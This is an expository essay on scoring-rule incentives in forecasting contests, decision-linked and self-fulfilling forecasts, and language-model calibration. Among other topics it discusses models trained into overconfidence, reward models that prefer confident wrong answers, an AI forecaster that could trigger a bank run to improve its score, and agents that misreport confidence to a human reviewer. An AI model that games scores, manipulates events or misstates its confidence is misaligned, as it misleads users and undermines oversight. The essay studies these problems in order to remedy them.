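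Suppose a forecaster believes 60%, and her rival's report is equally likely to be anywhere from 50% to 70%, whatever the outcome. Each percentage point she adds to her report puts it above another 5% of the rival's possible reports. Her chance of beating those reports rises from 40% to 60%, so her overall chance of winning rises by one percentage point. If winning is worth as much to her as 0.1 on the Brier score, she does best to report 65%. Someone who believes 40% should report 35% for the same reason, and someone who believes 50% gains nothing by moving either way.

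In this example, events given a 65% chance happen 60% of the time, so an observer might conclude that the forecaster is overconfident, even though her belief is perfectly calibrated and only her report is wrong. Lichtendahl and Winkler point out that a decision maker who understands the incentive can correct for it, but must know how much the forecaster cares about winning.

Contestants do behave this way. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) cites Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on the machine learning competition site Kaggle to predict US college basketball games. He modelled both the games and the forecasts his competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

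### Why the best forecaster often loses

Even if everyone is honest, the prize may not go to the best forecaster, the one whose probabilities are closest to the true ones. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a contest with 300 honest entrants and 100 questions whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. The entrants' typical errors were spread evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner most often ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the most accurate forecaster never won.

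This happened even though the better of two forecasters usually got the better score. An entrant with a typical error of 10 points beat one with a typical error of 15 points in 78% of the simulated contests. But the best forecasters made nearly the same forecasts and got nearly the same score, as if they were a single entrant. Weaker entrants' forecasts varied more, and some of these entrants happened to err toward the actual outcome on most questions.

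The effect is easiest to calculate when every event has a 50% chance. On 100 such questions, a perfect forecaster says 50% each time and gets a total Brier score of 25. An entrant who says 40% or 60% at random expects a total of 26, but has about a 14% chance of getting below 25. Against ten such opponents, the perfect forecaster stays unbeaten only about 23% of the time. So an entrant who knows that all the probabilities are 50% also has a reason to pick 40% or 60% at random. With 1,000 questions, the chance that one entrant guessing this way beats an honest rival is below 0.1%, although random forecasts closer to 50% would have a better chance.

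Real contests may favor good forecasters more than this simulation does. Aldous assumed that entrants' errors were independent, but people who read the same news tend to be wrong in the same direction. The result also depends on having nearly perfect forecasters among the entrants. When typical errors instead ranged from 15 to 45 points, better forecasters won more often than worse ones, but the few best still won less often than one might expect.

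### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues wanted a single-prize contest in which honesty is always the best strategy. They prove that this is impossible if the forecasts and outcomes fully determine the winner. Such a contest has finitely many possible results, but an entrant can report infinitely many probabilities, so some false reports must do exactly as well as the honest one.

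Their solution is to draw the winner at random, with better odds for better forecasts. They call the method ELF, for Event Lotteries Forecasting. With *n* entrants and a single event, it has four steps:

1. Score each forecast as 1 minus its Brier score, so that scores run from 0 to 1 and higher is better.
2. Start each entrant with a 1/*n* chance of winning.
3. Subtract the average score of the other entrants from each entrant's own score, divide the difference by *n*, and add the result to that entrant's chance.
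4. Draw the winner using these chances, which always add up to 100%.

An entrant can't change the other entrants' scores, so she can affect her chance of winning only through her own proper score, and honesty maximises it. Dividing each score by the total of all the scores instead wouldn't work, because that total may differ between outcomes, and entrants would then shift their forecasts towards the less likely outcome.

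*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an honest forecaster can't win. An event has a 50% chance of happening. Alice knows this, but Bob forecasts 90% and Charlie forecasts 10%. If the best score wins, Alice can't win by being honest, because Bob beats her if the event happens and Charlie beats her if it doesn't.

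| How the contest picks a winner | Alice's chance if she says 50% | Alice's chance if she says 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Best score | 0% | 50% |
| Lottery | 38.7% | 31.9% |

The lottery gives Alice a better chance than her two rivals, who each win 30.7% of the time when she is honest. But her advantage is small, and it can't grow much in a bigger field, because no entrant's chance can exceed 2/*n* in a field of *n*. With 300 entrants, a perfect forecaster would win less than 0.7% of the time. The penalty for lying is also tiny. In the contest between two people who believe 60%, reporting 61% lowers an entrant's chance from 50% to 49.995%.

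This may be the best honest method for two forecasters and one event. Witkowski and colleagues prove that it picks the better forecaster at least as often as any other honest method that treats entrants alike, responds smoothly to their reports and never favours the worse forecaster.

A contest with many events can hold one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of winning then approaches 100% as the number of independent events grows. Honesty is the best strategy in this version only if an entrant who learns about one event learns nothing about the others.

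Correlated election results can give an entrant a reason to misreport her beliefs. Suppose the same party tends to win in two neighbouring states, and an entrant's forecast for the second state will put her near the lead only if that party wins there. Her forecast for the first state affects her chance of winning the prize only in that case. She therefore does best to report the party's chance in the first state *given* that it wins the second, which is higher than the chance she actually believes. The organiser can avoid this by picking one event at random and holding a single lottery on it. Entrants then do best to report honestly for any set of events, but the limit of 2/*n* applies again.

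### How many events a contest needs

Frongillo and colleagues calculated how many independent events are enough to find a good forecaster. The next table applies their formulas to a contest that must have at least a 95% chance of choosing someone whose expected Brier score is within 0.1 of the best. This is a loose standard, since a forecaster with a score of 0.25 would qualify when the best is 0.15.

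| How the contest picks a winner | Events, 100 entrants | Events, 1,000 entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Best score, if everyone is honest anyway | 1,520 | 1,980 |
| Most lotteries won | 444,000 | 5.6 million |
| One weighted draw at the end | 166,000 | 212,000 |

The proofs show that these numbers are sufficient, but smaller ones may work in practice. How the numbers grow with the number of entrants is more informative. With ten times as many entrants, the separate lotteries require about thirteen times as many events, while the other two methods require only about 1.3 times as many. Frongillo and colleagues also prove that the number of events the lotteries need grows at least in proportion to *n* log *n*. For comparison, the Kaggle contest that Landgraf won had 442 entrants and the equivalent of 2,278 yes/no events.

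The weighted draw does not guarantee exactly honest forecasts. It adds up each entrant's scores over all the events and draws one winner, with chances proportional to e^(η × total score). Because η is small, one forecast changes an entrant's chance almost in proportion to its score, so the incentives are close to those of an ordinary proper score. For the numbers in the table, η is 0.0025, and an entrant whose report is more than one percentage point from their belief could do better with some closer report, whatever the rivals do. Finding a good forecaster among strategic entrants takes at most a constant factor more events than finding one among honest entrants.

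These results assume independent events, but real events are often correlated. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) gives the example of a playoff in which the early loss of a top-ranked team changes the other teams' chances. It extends the analysis to events that are correlated within blocks.

### The Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project was a large tournament in which volunteers gave probabilities for geopolitical events. The organisers ranked the volunteers by Brier score, gave the best 2% the title of "superforecaster" and a paid trip to a conference, and put them into elite teams for the following year.

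A prize for the top 2% creates a milder version of the same problem. Suppose an entrant's honest forecast is 50% on each of 100 questions, which gives her a total Brier score of 25. If the cut-off for the title is 24, she can't earn it honestly, but she has about a 3% chance if she picks 40% or 60% at random on each question. If the cut-off is 26, she is certain to earn the title with honest forecasts and would only put it at risk by gambling. The temptation to gamble is therefore strongest for people who expect to finish just outside the prizes.

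If luck or gambling had produced most of the top scores, the winners should have fallen back towards the average in the next season. Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, whom Aldous quotes, reported that superforecasters remained highly accurate for two further years across hundreds of questions. Staying near the top for that long requires both good calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, because the Brier score penalises forecasters who lack either. Aldous still thinks the role of luck in the selection deserves scrutiny, and working in elite teams may also have improved the superforecasters' accuracy.

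### Why a combined forecast can be more extreme

People who run tournaments often average many forecasts and then push the average towards 0% or 100%, which they call extremising. This can be the honest way to combine what several people know, even though it looks like the exaggeration that wins prizes.

Suppose an event starts with even odds, and each of three forecasters receives an independent clue that points the right way 70% of the time. All three clues point to "yes", so each forecaster honestly says 70%. Someone who sees all three forecasts has more evidence than any one forecaster. Each clue multiplies the odds of "yes" by 7/3, so the three together give odds of 343 to 27, or a probability of 92.7%. Events with three such clues happen 92.7% of the time, so the plain average of 70% would be badly calibrated.

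The right adjustment depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. If all three had seen the same clue, the honest combined forecast would be 70%. An organiser can estimate the adjustment from past questions and check it with a proper score. Witkowski and colleagues note that extremised averages consistently beat simple averages in practice.

The adjustment relies on honest individual forecasts. If each of the three people had already raised 70% to 85% to win a prize, an organiser who combined the reports in the same way would get more than 99%. Exaggeration can improve a plain average, however, because it makes up for some of the missing adjustment. Witkowski and colleagues describe a 2013 model in which the plain average of the forecasts competitors gave to win was more accurate than that of their honest forecasts.

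### Training language models on real events

A model asked to forecast a given event can't choose an easier claim, so its developers can reward it with the negated Brier score alone without encouraging it to give up. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, using a 14-billion-parameter model and yes/no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. They tested the model on 1,265 later questions, giving it news headlines from before each forecast. The best version was trained on 10,000 real questions and 100,000 generated ones, and combined seven forecasts per question.

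| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Trained model, GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |

Training improved both the Brier score and the expected calibration error (ECE), and the market did best on both. But among the trained models, the one with the second-best Brier score had a lower ECE than the one with the best.

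Standard GRPO, a training algorithm that divides rewards by their standard deviation, made the model far too confident. 39% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, including many at exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, that share was 8%.

This failure has the same cause as exaggeration in a contest. Bereket and Leskovec's arithmetic showed that when the algorithm compares two forecasts, only which one did better matters after the division, not by how much. The algorithm has unintentionally turned a proper score into a prize for first place.

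Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, trained a much larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters. It searched a news archive and gave probabilities for all the possible outcomes of an event, on several dates before the result. They rewarded each forecast with the negated Brier score and left out the division. On one set of 230 later events, the share of forecasts that gave the highest probability to the actual outcome rose from 41.6% to 50.5%, and the Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. (This version of the score adds up the errors over all outcomes, so its values are higher than those for yes/no questions.)

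Accuracy and the quality of the probabilities both improved over the untrained model, but that comparison can't show whether training for accuracy alone would have produced more right answers. Ye and colleagues also found that putting the division back made the Brier score worse while hardly changing accuracy, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

### AI forecasters against human experts

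The forecasting site Metaculus runs regular tournaments between AI forecasting bots and compares the best ones with its professional human forecasters. The next table, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), shows the bot team's average score per question against the professionals, where zero means equal performance.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
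| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The bots have nearly caught up, and the difference in the latest season is far from statistically significant. Individual professionals still took the top four places when Wilson ranked everyone together. Metaculus treats such individual rankings with caution because comparing more entrants raises the chance that luck puts someone in the wrong place.

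ForecastBench, a benchmark that also compares models with superforecasters, supports the same conclusion. An earlier update from the Forecasting Research Institute, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, gave the best model, GPT-4.5, a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction sites.

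The comparison is indirect, because the superforecasters gave their forecasts in 2024 and the newer models answered different questions. The institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Some models were also given market prices in their prompts, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* cites the benchmark's own finding that GPT-4.5 largely copied them. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result.) Copying an accurate price earns a good score, and may be honest if the model has no better information, but it reveals little about the model's own judgment.

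### How far a leaderboard resembles a prize for first place

Topping a model leaderboard attracts attention and customers, so a developer may care about rank much as a contestant does. The luck that Aldous described also affects these rankings. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard. Good Judgment reports that three of them had fallen below by mid-April, as more questions resolved. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared ForecastBench's entrants with the market prices available to them. None of the 527 forecasters in the data had demonstrably beaten those prices once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 26 would seem to beat the market at the usual 5% level even if all 527 were exactly as good as the market.

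The incentive to exaggerate is weaker for a model than for a human contestant. A model is rewarded during training, and in the experiments on real events, that reward depended on its own forecasts, not its rank. The pressure comes from the developer, who can choose between versions of a model or enter several. A developer who enters ten versions with slightly different forecasts and advertises the best has ten chances to get lucky, even if every version is honest.

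Prizes are also often less concentrated. Metaculus' *FutureEval* offers bot makers a share of $175,000 a year, which gives them less reason to gamble than a single prize would. They still have some reason to gamble unless their payment rises in strict proportion to a proper score.

Most leaderboards don't score stated probabilities, so exaggerating them doesn't improve a model's rank. But rewarding only first place can still make guessing worthwhile on a test that penalises wrong answers. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know", and ten models are tied before the last question. If nine abstain and one guesses with a 40% chance of being right, the guess lowers that model's expected score by 0.2 points. However, it gives the model a 40% chance of finishing first, compared with a 10% chance of winning a random tie-break if it had also abstained.

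Guessing to overtake the leader works only when the top scores are close. On Artificial Analysis's test, which awards the same points, Gemini 4 Carbon's 6-point lead on the index equals 180 points over all 3,000 questions, far too many for a rival to make up by luck.

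## When the stated confidence affects what happens next

A proper scoring rule makes honest reporting the best strategy only if the forecaster gains nothing from the report except its score. This condition fails if there is a prize for first place, or if the forecaster could otherwise benefit from stating a higher or lower number, such as by influencing a client's decision, changing the event itself or winning a rater's approval.

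Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports r. Besides the negated Brier score, she gets a bonus of w times r for sounding sure. Leaving out a term that she can't change, she expects

−(r − p)² + wr.

The slope in r is −2(r − p) + w, which is zero at r = p + w/2. With w = 0.1, she reports 75% when she believes 70%, which raises her bonus by 0.005 and her expected Brier penalty by 0.0025. Even a tiny bonus has some effect, because the penalty grows with the square of the size of the lie, while the bonus grows in proportion to it.

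A listener who knows w can subtract w/2 from the speaker's report to recover her belief, except near the top of the scale. With w = 0.1, she reports 100% whenever she believes 95% or more, so the listener can't tell a 5% risk of error from no risk. Under the logarithmic score, the same bonus raises a report of 70% only to about 72% and has almost no effect near 0% and 100%.

This bonus doesn't change which answer a model should give. If a developer adds it to the joint reward with k = 1, the expected reward for an answer with probability c of being right is c² + wc + w²/4, as long as the model's best report is below 100%. This reward rises with c, so the best policy is as accurate as before but exaggerates its confidence. A developer who can't remove the bonus can make the correctness and Brier terms ten times larger, which cuts the exaggeration to a tenth. Enlarging only the Brier term would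 eventually give the model an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose.

### When a decision follows the forecast

A company asks a consultant how likely a solar project and a wind project are to make a profit. It will build the one with the higher forecast, and it can grade only that forecast, because nobody will find out what the other project would have earned. The consultant believes that solar has a 60% chance and wind 10%. If she says so, the company builds solar and her expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.24. If she says 5% for solar and 10% for wind, it builds wind and her expected score is 0.09. She gets a better score by steering the company towards a project that will probably fail, because she is more certain of its outcome.

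Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no score can guarantee honesty here if the forecasts fully determine the choice, according to *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014). The company never tests the forecast for the project it rejects, so the consultant has no reason to make that forecast accurate.

Paying her only for improving on an earlier forecast doesn't help either. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the earlier forecast is two thirds for solar and 40% for wind. The consultant agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a one-third chance. If she is honest, the company builds wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. If she says that wind has no chance, the company builds solar, which she thinks is the worse project, and pays her for correcting the solar forecast.

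Their repair is to give every option some chance of being chosen and divide the consultant's score by that chance. Suppose the company builds the project with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. The honest consultant's expected score is then

0.9 × (0.24/0.9) + 0.1 × (0.09/0.1) = 0.33.

The chances cancel, so her expected score is the sum of the two Brier scores, whichever project she makes more likely. Saying 5% for solar would now worsen her expected score to about 0.63. Chen and colleagues compare the company to an overwhelmed teaching assistant who marks one question per exam. If the assistant might mark any question, and the rarely marked ones count for more, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

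The repair costs the company money because, one time in ten, the company builds a wind farm that it expects to fail, which lowers its chance of a profit from 60% to 55%. It could do this only one time in a hundred, but then it would have to multiply the score for the unlikely project by 100, and a rare chance event could determine most of the consultant's pay. The company also has to build the bad project when the draw selects it. If the consultant suspects that it won't, she has the same reasons to lie as before.

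A company that only wants to know its best option can avoid the lottery. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) consider an expert who recommends one action and forecasts its result. A share in the project gives the expert a reason to recommend the best action. To find out how good the expert thinks that action is, the company can offer more shares at rising prices, and the expert will buy until the price reaches what they think a share is worth. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every proper rule in this setting amounts to giving or selling shares.

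The joint reward with k = 1 is a rule of this kind. Suppose a whole share pays 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the price rises evenly from 0 for the first sliver to 1 for the last. An expert who gives success a chance of c buys a fraction c of the share for a total of c²/2. The profit is c − c²/2 after a success and −c²/2 after a failure. Doubling these gives 2c − c² and −c², the two payments in the joint reward. Training with that reward in effect sells the model shares in its own answer, so the model gains from choosing a good answer and from honestly stating the chance that the answer is right.

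Such a rule can give the expert a strict reason to be honest only about the expected value of the recommended action's result. For an answer that is either right or wrong, the expected value is the probability of being right, so nothing is missing. But a project that will earn exactly $1 million has the same expected value as one with an even chance of earning nothing or $2 million, and no proper rule gives the expert a strict reason to say which kind the recommended project is. Any extra payment for describing the risk correctly would favour projects with predictable results over better ones. A company that consults several experts also has to stop them from betting against the project, because an expert who did would profit from bad advice.

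A consultant may also have a stake in the decision, for example because she sells wind turbines. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Chen et al., 2011) proposes scoring rules that compensate such an expert for what she loses when the decision goes against her interests. Only the proper score then affects what she should say, but the company needs to know how much she stands to lose.

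*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) considers AI agents whose permission to act depends on their stated confidence. It proves that when some tasks exceed such an agent's reliable competence, the agent can't take the best action, report its confidence honestly and have full autonomy all at once.

### When the forecast changes the event

McCarthy's 1956 work on proper scores explicitly assumed that the forecaster can't influence the event, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) drops this assumption and counts a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after announcing it.

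Suppose a popular critic forecasts whether a new book will become a bestseller. If she says 80%, its chance is 80%, and every 10 points she adds to her forecast raise that chance by 2 points. The only honest forecast is 80%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.160. If she says 90%, the book's chance rises to 82% and her expected score improves to 0.154, although her forecast is now 8 points too high.

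She gains because a more certain event brings a better Brier score, and up to a point this outweighs the penalty for a less accurate forecast. In this example, her best report misses the true chance by 0.2 (the strength of her influence) times the report's distance from 50%, which is 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 percentage points. A critic whose honest forecast was 50% would have no reason to change it.

Stronger influence can produce much worse results. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper that publishes an AI's forecast of a bank run, and readers who use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The next table applies the Brier score to their formula for the readers' response.

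| Published chance of a run | Actual chance after publication | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% (honest) | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% (honest) | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% (honest) | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

A forecaster who cared only about this score would announce that a bank run was certain, which would nearly guarantee one. The bank would probably have survived the honest forecast of 10%.

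Changing the scoring rule helps only partly. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper score has cases where the only honest forecast isn't the best one. For yes/no events, they construct scores that make the error as small as the evaluator likes. But these scores reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others (for example, more at two thirds than at one half), so a model trained with one might learn little about the probabilities where accuracy is rewarded less. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) found a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate yes/no events, in a model that also includes audits.

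Another remedy is to have the forecaster search for the best forecast in steps. She treats the event's current chance as fixed, forecasts that chance, sees how it changes, and repeats. If the critic first forecasts 70%, the book's chance becomes 78%. She then forecasts 78%, which moves the chance to 79.6%, and she soon settles at 80%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that some training methods work this way and, under suitable conditions, lead to honest forecasts.

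The initial forecast may then determine the outcome. In the bank example, a forecaster who starts at 55% ends at 10%, and one who starts at 65% ends at 90%. Both final forecasts are honest, but only one is good for the bank. Oesterheld and colleagues also cite earlier proposals to have an AI forecast a world that its forecast can't influence. Training on past events avoids the problem too, because a forecast can't change a settled result.

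### Believing one falsehood to be right about ten other things

In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves described cases in which a person's private beliefs change the events they are about. In the best-known case, Emily sees a child playing on the grass. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out to play with probability 1 − x/2, where x is her confidence that the first child is there.

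If Emily believes her eyes, each of the other children has a 50% chance of coming out. Her best option is to believe 50% for each, which gives her a total Brier score of 2.5 over the eleven children. If she convinces herself that there is no child in front of her, all ten others will come out, and she can be certain of that. She is then completely wrong about one child and right about ten, so her total is only 1. Under a theory that people should make their beliefs as accurate as possible, it seems Emily should deny what she plainly sees.

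Some philosophers are willing to accept the trade. Others reply that the total leaves out most of what Emily believes. If she denies that the first child is there, she is also wrong about "the first and second children are both outside" and many other combined claims. Averaged over all the distinct claims she could build from the eleven facts with "and", "or" and "not", her Brier score is about 0.25 if she believes what she sees and 0.50 if she doesn't. This reply works if all those claims count equally, but an exam with only the eleven original questions would still reward the false belief.

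Another reply is that we should judge a belief by how well it fits the world rather than by its effects. The first child is on the grass whatever the other ten do, so certainty that she is there fits best. The remedy for self-affecting forecasts is similar, in that the forecaster treats the event's chance as given. Greaves found that no decision theory for beliefs matched our intuitions in every case, and took this to support the view that rational belief isn't a matter of choosing beliefs for their good consequences.

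### When listeners prefer confident answers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model trained on human ratings grades the language model's answers. When raters favour answers that sound sure, the reward model learns to score confident answers higher. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found a bias against uncertain language in the data developers use for this training.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, looked for the same bias in reward models. They took pairs of better and worse responses from a standard test set and added a random confidence score to each response. When two copies of a response differed only in that score, the reward models consistently rated the copy with a confidence of 7 to 10 above the one with 0 to 3, whether the response was the better or the worse of its pair. Leng and colleagues also compared two language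 models before and after preference training. The models' stated confidence varied widely before training and was mostly near the top of the scale afterwards.

More recent reward models have a similar bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five in *One Bias After Another* by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it, whereas a proper scoring rule would score the hedged version higher.

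It is reasonable to prefer a direct right answer to a hedged one, and a proper score also ranks the direct answer higher. But the reward models' preference for direct answers was too strong. Their accuracy in choosing right answers over wrong ones fell by 22.6% on average when the right answer was the hedged one. Under the joint reward with k = 1, by contrast, a right answer never scores below 0 and a wrong one never scores above 0, whatever confidence the model states.

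The survey *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports earlier work finding that reward models gave higher rewards to plain statements than to statements with words that stress certainty, and gave negative rewards to hedged statements. A model can therefore get most of the extra reward just by leaving out its doubts.

Developers can reduce the bias without losing accuracy. Leng and colleagues retrained a reward model to score better responses higher when they state high confidence, and worse responses higher when they state low confidence. When they used it to train Llama3-8B, the expected calibration error on grade-school mathematics was 6.4 points lower than with ordinary training, and accuracy was 2.7 points higher. Fein and colleagues found the direction in each reward model's internal activity that separates hedged answers from direct ones, and removed it. The reward models then tended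 to score hedged answers above direct ones on the questions they had judged wrongly, and their general accuracy didn't fall significantly.

These repairs oppose overconfidence, but they don't necessarily make the honest probability the best report. In a second method, Leng and colleagues adjust the reward by

2 × (reward − recent average) × (stated confidence − 0.5).

This is linear in the stated confidence, so a model does best to state 100% if it expects an above-average reward and 0% if it expects a below-average one. The method needs no answer key, which is convenient for open-ended questions, but it ties confidence to the reward model's score for the answer rather than to whether the answer is right.

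Correcting a different bias can also make a model overconfident. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with one of the reward models that Fein and colleagues had tested. This training alone didn't change the model's stated confidence or accuracy, so a biased reward model doesn't always produce a more confident language model. When they added a penalty for long responses, the responses became shorter, but the model became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Lamparth and colleagues argue that length and confidence are correlated, so blocking one way to raise the reward pushed training towards the other. They surveyed 30 published attempts to remove such biases and found none that reported enough evidence to rule out this kind of substitution.

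Current models still seldom hedge their mistakes. *Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026) found that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedging only weakly distinguished wrong answers from right ones, with an AUROC of 0.56.

Hedging a model's wrong answers may lower users' trust in those answers without much lowering their trust in its right ones. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people could accept or reject an AI partner's responses. When the researchers hedged all the wrong responses and none of the right ones, acceptance of wrong responses fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of right responses fell from 79% to 74%, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

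The researchers also let the AI's own uncertainty determine which responses it hedged. It hedged 29 wrong responses and 13 right ones. Acceptance then fell by 16 points on the wrong responses it had hedged and by 18 points on right responses overall, though neither drop was statistically significant. If these drops are real, the better a system can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, the less it loses by admitting doubt and the less it gains by hiding it.

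## What an unavoidable trade-off would mean for AI alignment

Most of the accuracy costs that researchers have measured are small, and some disappeared under a better training method. Suppose, though, that some cost always remained, so that the best-performing model was never quite the honest one. People who work on AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend, would then have to worry about competition as well as technique. The worry can be put as an argument in four steps:

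1. Developers keep the versions of a model that score best on measured performance.
2. Honest uncertainty lowers measured performance.
3. Developers who drop honesty therefore win customers from those who keep it.
4. Over time, honest models disappear from the market.

### Testing the selection argument

Developers select models on measured scores. If versions that abstain less score higher, an engineer who compares a dozen versions and keeps the top scorer will end up with a model that bluffs, even if the engineer never wanted a dishonest one.

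Still, developers care about more than accuracy. When Kalai and colleagues announced their work on OpenAI's website in September 2025, they argued that models shouldn't be ranked by accuracy, and used the SimpleQA comparison, in which the company's newer model was less accurate, to make the case. SimpleQA is one test among many, so OpenAI gave up little by publicizing the result, but a company that selected strictly for accuracy would hardly have done so.

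Abstaining lowers a model's accuracy, but adding an honest probability to its best guess doesn't, as long as the grader accepts hedged answers. Selecting models for accuracy then neither rewards nor penalizes honesty, so honesty may still decline, but even a modest reward for it could prevent that.

The claim that dishonest competitors win is the weakest, since it assumes that customers choose models by their scores. A law firm that has to deal with the consequences of citing invented court cases may prefer a model that scores two points lower but flags its doubts, though someone chatting for fun may well prefer the confident one.

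### How the size of the cost decides the outcome

AI safety researchers call such a loss an alignment tax, meaning the accuracy, speed or money a developer gives up by building a system that behaves as intended instead of the best-performing one that doesn't. The loss may not be in accuracy. For example, the RLCR model of Damani and colleagues lost little accuracy but wrote much longer answers, which cost more to generate.

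A toy model of competition illustrates why the size of the tax matters. In a large population of developers, half start out honest. In each round of releases, developers are paired at random, and the lower scorer in each pair copies the higher scorer's policy on honesty. Apart from the effect of honesty, the gap between two rivals' scores is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 7 points.

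| Effect of honesty on the score | Chance of beating a dishonest rival | Honest share after 3 rounds | Honest share after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15 points | 2% | 0.7% | almost 0 |
| −5 points | 24% | 15% | 0.1% |
| −1 point | 44% | 42% | 24% |
| +1 point | 56% | 58% | 76% |

If honesty lowers a model's test score by 15 points, honest models disappear almost at once. If it lowers the score by 1 point, their share takes about ten rounds to halve, which leaves time for someone to find a better training method or change the test. If nobody does, the share keeps falling, to about 9% after twenty rounds.

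In the last row, customers value honest confidence as highly as 2 points of accuracy, so a model that loses 1 point by being honest has a net advantage of 1 point, and the same process spreads honesty. Most of the losses that teams reported from joint rewards were about 2 points or less, which customers' preferences could plausibly outweigh. The 7-point loss that Lee and Lee found with one model would be much harder to offset.

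### How the remedy depends on the cause

If the metric is the only thing that penalises honesty, the honest model scores lower on the test but is no worse at anything else. A customer can find this out by running a private trial, and evaluators can remove the penalty by changing the scoring. Coordinating that change is difficult, because there are hundreds of accuracy-based tests, according to Kalai and colleagues, and fixing one changes very little.

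Better tests wouldn't help when users reward confidence. That problem requires changing who pays for mistakes, for example with a contract that makes the developer pay for errors the model marked as nearly certain. The developer then has a reason to train the model to make fewer of them, even if users like the confident tone.

Limited capacity would be the hardest cause of the trade-off to remove. A developer could add parameters to make room for self-assessment, but a rival could use the same parameters to improve accuracy, so the performance loss would shrink without disappearing. Kalai and colleagues doubt that capacity matters much, because calibration takes far less computation than accuracy. They note that a small model that knows no Māori can simply say "I don't know" when asked a question in it, while a model that knows some Māori has the harder task of working out how confident it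 should be. By that reasoning, honest uncertainty could become more difficult for a while as a model learns.

An accuracy loss caused by the training method lasts only until someone finds a better method. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, rewarding the answer and the confidence separately has already removed the loss. Competition can still delay this research, because developers get little public credit for calibration while the main leaderboards leave it out.

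### Why a reviewer needs honest confidence

Suppose an AI agent completes 200 tasks for a company, and a reviewer doesn't check any task that the agent marks with at least 95% confidence. If the agent marks every task 95%, about 10 errors get through if it is honest and well calibrated, compared with 80 if it is right only 60% of the time.

The reviewer's rule is sensible if a check takes one hour and an error that slips through takes 20 hours to repair. Waiving 200 checks saves 200 hours. The honest agent's 10 errors take 200 hours to repair, so the reviewer breaks even, as expected at the threshold. The other agent's 80 errors take 1,600 hours to repair. The rule fails for that agent only because the number the reviewer relies on is false.

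Calibration alone isn't enough for the reviewer either. Suppose the agent knows it has a 99% chance of being right on half the tasks and 91% on the other half, but reports 95% for all 200. These reports are calibrated, but 10 errors get through. If the agent reported what it knew, the reviewer would check the 91% half, which contains 9 of the 10 errors, and let only one through.

The reviewer can catch overconfidence this large with little work by checking a random sample anyway. If the reviewer checks 20 of the 200 tasks and stops trusting an agent that made four or more errors, the honest agent has a 1.6% chance of failing, and the agent that is right 60% of the time has the same chance of passing.

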